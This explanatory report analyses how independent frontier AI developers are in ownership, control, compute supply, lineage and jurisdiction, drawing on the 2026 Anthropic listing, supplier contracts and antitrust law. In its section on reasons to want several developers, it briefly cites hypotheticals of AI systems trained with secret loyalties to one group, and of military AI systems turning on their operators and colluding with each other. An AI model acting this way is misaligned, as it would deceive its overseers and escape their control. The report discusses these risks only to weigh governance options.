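# What independence between frontier AI developers must mean for different risks

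## What does it mean for two AI developers to be independent?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few organisations do this because it takes scarce staff, a great deal of money and very large amounts of computing hardware. Much of the debate over how to govern AI starts from how few they are. Economists want several developers so that none can set prices alone. People who fear that someone might use AI to seize a state also want several, as do people who fear that the AI systems a society relies on might all fail at once. All three groups tend to reason from the number of developers.

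Counts of frontier AI developers usually come to five or six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business, still often called xAI). Including China's six leading AI firms brings the total to eleven, though Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that those six together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but only eight at the "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance a customer can buy at a given price. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes an industry that two giants seem to dominate, with Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep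 up. Fortune (2026) refers only to "a handful of AI labs in the U.S. and China".

Each of these totals depends on a different test of which developers belong at the frontier: hardware, value for money, or revenue. Counting this way also assumes that every company on the list is separate from the others. That assumption needs its own check, because two companies can have different chief executives but the same landlord.

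A *model* is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Today's models learn to do this from data, and a *frontier model* is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. *Compute* is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to include the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. *Distillation* trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model, which may belong to a different company.

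### Five kinds of independence

Whether two AI developers are independent depends on the pressure being considered, which may come from an owner, a director, a supplier, an inherited flaw or a government. If a pressure that affects one developer also affects the other, the two are not independent with respect to that pressure, even if they are separate in other ways. These five pressures give five kinds of independence.

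Two developers have *ownership independence* when no party holds a financial interest in both that is large enough to change how either behaves. A pension fund that owns a thousandth of each doesn't count, because it has no influence on either. Google DeepMind and Anthropic plausibly lack ownership independence. Google owns DeepMind outright and has a sizable investment in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), so it stands to gain when either does well. Two developers wholly owned by different founders would have ownership independence.

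*Decision independence* means that no person or body can direct or veto the important choices of both developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have it as companies, because Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and neither answers to the other or to a common boss. Google Brain and DeepMind did not have it in the years before they merged in 2023. They had their own staff and research, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, controlled both and could merge them. Financial interest and control often go together, but either can exist without the other. An investor can hold a passive stake in two rivals, meaning shares that earn profits but carry no votes or control, and so benefit from both without being able to direct either. One person could also sit on both boards without owning any shares.

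Two developers have *compute independence* if no single supplier of chips, cloud capacity or power can stop or slow both. OpenAI and Anthropic lack it. Epoch AI reports that they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI have it at the level of data centres, since each can use buildings and machines that its parent company owns. But they share suppliers further up the supply chain. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), a summary of work by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, identifies three firms at chokepoints: ASML in chipmaking equipment, SK Hynix in memory and TSMC in fabrication. It is hard to name two leading developers that could both withstand a disruption at all three.

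Two developers have *lineage independence* when their models do not descend from the same models, data, methods or contractors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lacks lineage independence from Alibaba and Meta for a set of small models it released in January 2025, because it built them by training existing Alibaba and Meta models on the outputs of its own larger model. Two chess programs, IBM's Deep Blue and DeepMind's AlphaZero, are a clear example of lineage independence. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on fast search and on rules for judging positions that engineers tuned with the help of grandmasters. AlphaZero, twenty years later, learned by playing against itself and used no human games. Present-day frontier models offer no example as clear, because nearly all of them use the same basic neural network design, the transformer.

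The fifth kind is *jurisdictional independence*, which means that no single government can lawfully compel both developers. OpenAI and Anthropic lack it because both are American. The US government has used its power over developers, intervening twice in about five weeks of summer 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI and Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, come close to having it because neither the US nor the Chinese government can order the engineers at both companies to stop work. A third government could still set conditions for whatever either company sells on its territory.

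OpenAI and Anthropic are independent with respect to some risks but not others, so a plain yes or no is of little use. If OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Anthropic's management would stay where it was. If a cloud company that rents to both had a long outage, both might slow down, and a US government order could reach both at the same time. Their shared history is harder to classify. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, as Axios notes, and presumably brought some of their working methods with them, but that is a much weaker link than training one company's model on the other's outputs.

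Independence comes in degrees. A developer that rents a tenth of its compute from one firm can lose that firm and carry on with some inconvenience, but a developer that rents nine tenths from it cannot. A supplier also has less power over a developer that could replace it in a week than over one that would need three years.

Dependence can also run in one direction. SpaceX has begun to rent data-centre capacity to outside customers, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and Google among them. In *أبراج التكنولوجيا المترنحة*, the columnist Braithwaite writes that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX billions of dollars for this capacity, and treats the deal as a case of a less integrated company having to accept a stronger one's terms. If SpaceX withdrew the capacity, Anthropic would have fewer chips to run its models. If Anthropic closed, SpaceXAI would keep all its chips, and its parent would lose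 rental income, which could hurt, but not the means to train a model. Distillation also creates one-way dependence, because a defect in the teacher model can pass to the student, but problems that later arise in the student cannot pass back to the teacher.

### Separate organisations and separate failures

Everything so far has been about organisational independence, that is, whether two bodies are separate and what can move them both. Statisticians and safety engineers use the same word for something else. Two failures are statistically independent when news of one leaves the odds of the other unchanged. If P(A) is the probability that model A fails on a given request and P(B) the probability that model B does, then statistical independence means

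P(A and B fail) = P(A) × P(B)

If two models each fail on 1 request in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of requests, or 100 in a million. A user who sends each request to both models, and can tell when either fails, is left without a good response a hundred times less often than a user with one model.

Now suppose the two models share a flaw that causes half of each one's failures. Each model still fails on 10,000 of a million requests, but 5,000 of those failures now occur on the same requests for both. Each model's other 5,000 failures are spread at random, and about 25 of them coincide. The models therefore fail together on about 5,025 requests, roughly fifty times as many as before. When A fails, the chance that B also fails is about 50%, up from 1%. Someone who tested each model alone would measure a 1% failure rate in both scenarios and could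 not tell them apart.

The second scenario is an example of *correlated failure*, in which several models fail on the same occasions more often than they would by chance. The flaw behind it is a *common cause*, which is a single event, flaw or actor that affects several developers or models at once. A common cause can also lie outside the models. For example, a power cut at a data centre that serves two companies takes both of their products offline, however differently the companies trained their models.

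Neither sense of independence guarantees the other. Two companies with different owners, managers and governments may have bought training examples from the same contractor, who made the same mistake in both batches. One company could run a neural network alongside a program its engineers wrote by hand, under the same manager, and find that the two almost never fail on the same input. Even full lineage independence gives a reason to expect uncorrelated failures but doesn't guarantee them, because some requests may be hard for any system.

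Writers on AI use "independent" in both senses, often without saying which. Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth as several layers of "independent safeguards", so that if one fails, others remain in place. They need the statistical sense, because a second layer that fails whenever the first does adds nothing, even if a different company supplied it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western governments should merge their countries' leading AI efforts, uses the organisational sense when it argues that several projects would leave "more independent centers of power". Those centres could be independent in this sense even if all their models had the same blind spot.

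### Three reasons to want several developers

The oldest reason for wanting developers to be independent is commercial. A developer that raises its prices or lets its product get worse will lose customers if they can switch to a developer that hasn't done the same. There are signs that this is happening. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and developers have tended to stay on its economic frontier for only a few months. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several business customers said their IT departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. For this purpose, two developers are independent if, when one raises its prices, the other keeps its own steady and wins customers.

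A second group of writers wants rivals that can expose or resist a power grab, meaning an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state, or comparable power, without legitimate authority. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three things that would make a power grab easier: AI workforces loyal only to the head of an institution, exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, and secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Forethought argues for several projects partly because rivals have both the expertise to find a secret loyalty and a motive to publicise it. A lone project would also have no competitor pressing it to sell its best systems, so its leaders could more easily keep them to themselves. However, the person attempting the power grab may not work at an AI company.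 In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%. Nonplus acknowledges that these are largely gut estimates.

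The remaining purpose of independence is to keep models from all failing together, which concerns the systems more than the firms. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects societies to rely on AI for protection against AI, using it to patch software, audit markets and eventually run armies, and she expects developers to train all these systems in broadly similar ways. In her worst case, the AI systems of the American and Chinese militaries turn against their operators and cooperate with each other, even though their goals differ and no company or government controls both. Naam, who is far more hopeful about a world of many AI systems, wants developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs" (*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, 2026). His proposal works only if the checking model catches what the first model misses, and the fact that a different company built it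 does not show that it will.

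## Who owns, directs and supplies today's leading developers?

The table below describes eight developers as of late November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba have listed shares or belong to a company that does, and securities law requires those companies to disclose their large shareholders. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are private. Public information about OpenAI and Mistral comes mostly from voluntary announcements by the companies and their investors, while information about DeepSeek comes largely from press reports.

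| Developer | Main owners | Who decides | Compute suppliers | Home jurisdiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft; the non-profit OpenAI Foundation; staff; investors including SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints; Sam Altman is chief executive | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others | United States |
| Anthropic | Amazon (about 14.6%); Google (about 13.4%); founders, staff and public shareholders | A board of seven: a trust elects four, the founders can fill three; Dario Amodei is chief executive | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | United States |
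| Google | Alphabet's public shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of Alphabet's votes; Sundar Pichai is chief executive | Its own data centres and chips, plus capacity from SpaceX | United States |
| Meta | Public shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Its own data centres, plus some rented capacity; mainly Nvidia and AMD chips | United States |
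| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders, of whom Elon Musk is the largest | Musk, who holds most of the votes | SpaceX's own Colossus data centres; Nvidia chips | United States |
| DeepSeek | Its founder Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Liang | Its own Nvidia chips; some Huawei chips | China |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Public shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | A board; a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of its members | Its own cloud; Nvidia chips and its own designs | China |
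| Mistral | Founders; the Dutch company ASML (about 11% in September 2025); venture funds | The founders, led by Arthur Mensch | Its own data centre near Paris and rented capacity; Nvidia chips | France |

No name appears twice in the "who decides" column, so any two of these developers have decision independence. The columns for owners and suppliers do overlap. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer on the list. The people who decide also tend to own much less of the company than their power suggests. Anthropic is the best example of this because it had to publish the details in autumn 2026.

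### Anthropic's shareholders and its voters

Anthropic became the first specialist frontier developer to sell stock to the public when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, and gives a total for both sales of about $119.5 billion before fees.

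An ordinary share usually gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who runs it. Anthropic has split these rights into separate classes of stock. The five classes below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
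| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
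| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The founders' single share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so the founders can choose those three directors regardless of how everyone else votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their job is to help keep it to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

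If every public shareholder wanted a board that cared more about profit, they would still lose the vote for three seats by 49.9% to 50.1%, and they would have no vote on the other four. Amazon and Google couldn't vote with them for the three seats.

Amazon and Google are nonetheless among Anthropic's largest owners. Asianet Newsable reports that in a filing of 17 November, Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% of its stock after the sale and Google 13.7%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, gives the final prospectus figures as 14.6% and 13.4%. Those later figures exclude 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale bought under an option. Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares, so the extra ones reduce each stake by about 0.15 of a percentage point.

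Amazon's financial interest in the company is larger than its current ownership share. It made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A cap on Amazon's ownership stops some of the notes from converting, and Amazon chose not to waive it. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own about 23.8% of the company.

The filing of 17 November also implies that about 43% of Anthropic's stock is Class N, which has no vote, since Amazon's shares made up 14.7% of all the stock and 33.9% of Class N. The founders, by contrast, hold voting Class A shares, which total about 1.7 billion, including some options, according to figures listed by Financial Express. Google alone holds slightly more shares than that but has no say in who sits on the board.

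Power inside Anthropic is harder to locate than the four-to-three split suggests. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) notes that the trust doesn't run daily operations, so Amodei and his managers still decide what to train and whom to sell it to. The trustees alone decide who sits on the trust. According to Zinner, they appoint new trustees by majority vote to one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five seats was vacant at the time of the prospectus. One of the four directors the trustees elect needs an additional approval.

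The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as favouring the founders, who can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left, because the founders' special share eventually lapses. For now, the founders and the trust share control of Anthropic and can block each other on some questions, and neither is an outside investor.

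That makes Amazon's and Google's holdings passive stakes. But both companies also have contracts with Anthropic, and five of the seven buyers in the private sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. For some buyers, the purchase replaced money they had already promised. Google had offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, subject to conditions. It has now paid $10 billion of that for shares, which leaves $10 billion on offer. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and has now paid half of that early.

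Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Amazon also has a credit facility for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which cites Amazon's quarterly report, Anthropic can draw on the facility as Amazon delivers compute, and the facility closes thirty months after Anthropic's listing.

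These contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on the money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, so a supplier could have some influence over Anthropic without any votes. Zinner adds that these contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and nothing in the filings he describes suggests that one has.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027. The best evidence about its ties with Microsoft comes from two announcements by the companies themselves.

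The first dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Anthropic has the same legal form. After the reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Both shares have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock, including $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics. The Foundation appoints the whole board, so Microsoft has no more power to choose directors at OpenAI than Amazon has at Anthropic.

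Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so if OpenAI closed, Microsoft could keep building on the models it already had. Anthropic's Class N stock carries no similar right. Those shares are the same as the ones the public can buy, except that they have no vote and there are rules on converting them.

Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports citing unnamed sources put at 20%. Because the payments depend on revenue rather than profit, Microsoft receives them even when OpenAI is losing money. Even if Microsoft sold all its shares in OpenAI, it would still benefit from growth in OpenAI's sales.

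The two companies loosened these terms in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap. Under the 2025 terms, the payments would have ended once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of valuable work.

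OpenAI also depends on Microsoft for computing, though less than it once did. In October 2025 it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and it has described its deal with Oracle as worth more than $300 billion over five years.

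OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it, part of it subject to conditions. Microsoft joined the private sale of Anthropic stock in November. The two big cloud companies each started out backing one developer and now have money in both. Whether such holdings make OpenAI and Anthropic compete less hard is a question for economists, and the answer depends partly on how large each holding is relative to the investor's other business.

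### Rivals that rent to each other

Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic rents chips from three of these four. It has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

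Anthropic has relied on Amazon longer than on any other supplier. It calls Amazon's cloud division its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a funding announcement republished by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The announcement also mentions up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, put Anthropic's cloud commitments at $111 billion to Google and $31 billion to Microsoft.

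All three companies sell Anthropic's AI models as well as their own. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its revenue through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to a Reuters report relayed in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud providers might favour their own products over Anthropic's in price, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A listed company has to describe what could go wrong, so the warning isn't evidence that any provider has favoured its own products.

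Google has also supported Anthropic's expansion by guaranteeing rent payments. In December 2025 the data centre company Hut 8 announced a fifteen-year, $7 billion lease on a site in Louisiana meant for Anthropic's use. The tenant is a smaller cloud firm, Fluidstack, and Google has to pay the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. Ownership figures for Anthropic don't include this guarantee, but it gives Google another reason to care whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

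The tie between Anthropic and SpaceX is newer and more surprising. In February 2026 Elon Musk was still calling Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. By May he had rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic soon added capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model.

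In May, SpaceX reported in the prospectus for its own share sale that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December, and the total could reach $120.5 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). At that rate Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with its total revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

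Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. It bought a stake in the company in 2015, eight years before Musk founded xAI.

Less is certain about Google and OpenAI. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun to rent Google's chips. OpenAI replied that it was testing some of them and had no plans to use them on a large scale. A report based on an unnamed source is much weaker evidence than a signed prospectus, because a company can face legal action if its prospectus misleads investors.

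Nvidia is both an investor and a supplier in many of these deals. It has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, all of which use its chips, and Hindustan Times reports that it was to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the private sale. Some of that money may come back to Nvidia as chip orders, since Anthropic intends to spend part of what it raised on compute. Nvidia gains when any of these developers grows, largely regardless of which one.

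### Can a supplier take its capacity back?

Only the SpaceX agreements have published terms that clearly let a supplier withdraw. According to SpaceX's prospectus, either side could end them on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) multiplied the monthly fee over three years to reach its headline figure, but the agreements aren't guaranteed to last that long.

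On 28 May, Musk described the deal differently, writing on X that it was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX's filing had not mentioned six months, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. Musk promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce.

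The October filing settles part of this. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' documents and found that either side could still leave on 90 days' notice, but not as early as before. There are now two agreements, and the earliest date for giving notice is January 2027 under one and March 2027 under the other. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the capacity under the first in early April and the rest at the end of May. All of it would be gone within about six months of Anthropic receiving the last of it.

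That would hurt Anthropic, which has warned investors that its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a major one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. It would also hurt SpaceX, whose AI division took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and lost about $2.5 billion. Anthropic's payments at the full rate would come to more than eleven times that quarter's revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is already SpaceX's largest customer. Each company therefore depends on the other, although Anthropic would find it harder to replace a data centre in 90 days than SpaceX would to replace the money.

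Anthropic's other contracts seem harder to end, at least for Anthropic. 24 Chasa reports that about 80% of its computing commitments fall under agreements that it can't cancel or that require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Such terms protect the supplier's income but don't show when the supplier may stop supplying, so a developer could be unable to leave a contract that the other side can end.

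This kind of evidence is public mainly because Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares in 2026. OpenAI's contracts may contain similar or stronger exit clauses, but outsiders cannot easily check. Whether a supplier or government could use such a clause to coerce a developer depends on the clause's wording and on how quickly the developer could find chips elsewhere.

### One manufacturer behind most of the chips

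A developer can protect itself against losing any one supplier by renting from several, and Anthropic has done this more thoroughly than most. It uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If Nvidia stopped selling to it, Anthropic would have to rewrite some software and wait for new deliveries, but it could still run its models on Google's and Amazon's chips.

Those three companies design their own chips but, like AMD, pay a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture them. Estimates commonly put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced processors at about 90%. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China that make anything comparable, and moving a design to one of them takes years because engineers have to adapt it to a different manufacturing process.

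Using chips from several designers therefore does not protect a developer from an earthquake, a blockade or a long power cut in Taiwan. Anthropic told investors that natural disasters, tension with China, power failures and trade restrictions are among the threats to its chip supply, according to NDTV Profit. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but Newsbeast reports that Anthropic considers the expansion of production outside Taiwan to be at an early stage.

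The other two chokepoints, chipmaking equipment and memory, are about as concentrated. ASML, which owns part of Mistral, has no rival in making the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. In fast memory, SK Hynix has only two serious rivals, Samsung and Micron. Micron and TSMC's investment arm became shareholders in Anthropic with the November sale, so two of the chokepoint suppliers now gain when one particular customer does well. Their stakes are small. The four largest known purchases in the private sale total about $23.5 billion of the $26 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion for Micron, Microsoft and TSMC together.

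Chinese developers are a partial exception. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and has barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose methods are some years behind TSMC's, now makes most of Huawei's AI processors. DeepSeek and Alibaba still use many Nvidia chips, which TSMC made. But if production in Taiwan stopped, they could keep buying some new processors made in China, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have almost no other supplier.

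## Which kind of independence does market competition need?

Rival companies that agree on a price usually break the law, while one company that sets the prices of all its own products does not. So judges had to work out when two companies count as one long before anyone sold AI models.

In the United States, the question arises under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, and in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and had tried to discourage banks and suppliers from dealing with a new competitor. A jury concluded that Copperweld and Regal had conspired. The Court overturned the verdict, reasoning that a parent can take control of its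 subsidiary at any moment, even if it normally lets the subsidiary run itself, so an agreement between them doesn't join previously separate interests.

The same reasoning led to the opposite result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams had set up a joint company to license their names and logos, and it gave Reebok the exclusive right to make hats with them for ten years. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued, and the teams replied that they were a single enterprise. The Court unanimously disagreed. Each team has its own owners and managers, and the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts could compete to license their logos to the same hat maker. The test is whether an agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking", and sharing the profits doesn't turn rivals into one firm. The ruling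 required a lower court to examine the Reebok deal's effects, but didn't make the deal illegal.

This test is close to decision independence. OpenAI and Anthropic pass it, even though Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both, because different people set their prices. Google and its DeepMind laboratory fail it. Partly owned companies are harder to classify. The Court expressly left them out of its Copperweld ruling, and the law firm Reed Smith (2010) argued that American Needle made their status less certain, since under a literal reading a subsidiary with a few minority shareholders could count as separate from its parent.

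European Union law reaches a similar result through the concept of an *undertaking*, which the EU's Court of Justice defined in *Höfner and Elser* (1991) as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. Several companies count as one undertaking if one of them decides how the others behave in the market. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009) the court presumed that a parent company decides how a wholly owned subsidiary behaves, unless the parent can prove otherwise. In *Goldman Sachs* (2021) it extended the presumption to an investor that held all the votes in a cable maker, even though the investor owned only about 84% of the shares for part of the time. Google's stake in Anthropic, by contrast, gives it a claim on profits but no votes.

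The UK's merger rules can apply at a much lower level of influence. *Open and shut*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists three levels of control: material influence, control in practice, and legal control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without controlling it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) generally presumes that a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes has material influence, and it may look for such influence from 15%. When the broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its rival ITV in 2006, the authorities concluded that the stake threatened competition, and the government ordered BSkyB to cut it to below 7.5%.

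### How a stake without votes can raise prices

A company that owns a non-voting stake in a competitor has a reason to raise its own prices, even though it cannot set the competitor's. Suppose Google raises the price of its AI models and some customers leave for Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gets back part of the lost profit. Raising the price therefore costs Google less than it would cost a company with no stake.

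A standard model of two firms shows the size of the effect. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises:

P = 1 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂

Production costs nothing. Firm 2 maximises its own profit, P × q₂. Firm 1 owns a share s of firm 2 and maximises its own profit plus that share of its rival's:

P × q₁ + s × P × q₂

Each firm picks its best output given what the other produces:

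q₁ = (1 − (1 + s)q₂) / 2 and q₂ = (1 − q₁) / 2

Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (1 − s) / (3 − s), q₂ = 1 / (3 − s), P = 1 / (3 − s)

With no stake, each firm produces a third of a unit and the price is 0.333. If s is 13.7%, the share of Anthropic that Google was expected to hold after the November sale, the price is about 0.349, roughly 5% higher. Firm 1 cuts its output to 0.301, and firm 2 raises its output to 0.349, which only partly offsets the cut. If s is 100%, the price reaches 0.5, the price a monopolist would charge.

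The effect of partial ownership on price shrinks as more rivals enter the market. If one of N firms owns a share s of another, the price is 1 / (N + 1 − s).

| Number of firms | Price with no stake | Price with one 13.7% stake | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 2.3% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate for AI. Chips and electricity cost money, AI models differ from one another, and developers mostly set prices rather than quantities. In the quantity model, most of the gain goes to firm 2, whose profit rises by about 10% while firm 1's own business shrinks by 5%. If the firms set prices instead, a higher price at firm 1 would usually lead firm 2 to raise its own, and both could gain.

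Nvidia's holdings in OpenAI and Anthropic raise a different problem because Nvidia is mainly their chip supplier. Economists call an investor's stakes in rival firms *common ownership*. Nvidia's stakes can weaken competition only if the managers of one developer consider what Nvidia would gain from the other. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) separates an owner's claim on profits from its influence over decisions and shows that the effect on prices depends on both. An owner with shares in two rivals but no influence over either would like them to compete less hard but could not make them do so.

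### The argument over airline fares

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from US airlines. The same fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, hold large stakes in most of the big carriers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) uses the fact that different airlines compete on different routes, so the overlap in large shareholders between competitors varies by route.

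The three economists tracked each airline's fares on each route from 2001 to 2014. They measured concentration with an index, the sum of the airlines' squared market shares, and added points for pairs of airlines with the same owners. The added points came to about ten times the increase that US authorities would have presumed harmful in a merger. Fares tended to rise when common ownership on a route rose, and the economists estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

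Airlines' shareholders might change for reasons connected with fares, so the study also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager. Fares on particular routes didn't motivate that deal, but it put more airline shares under one manager. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership most.

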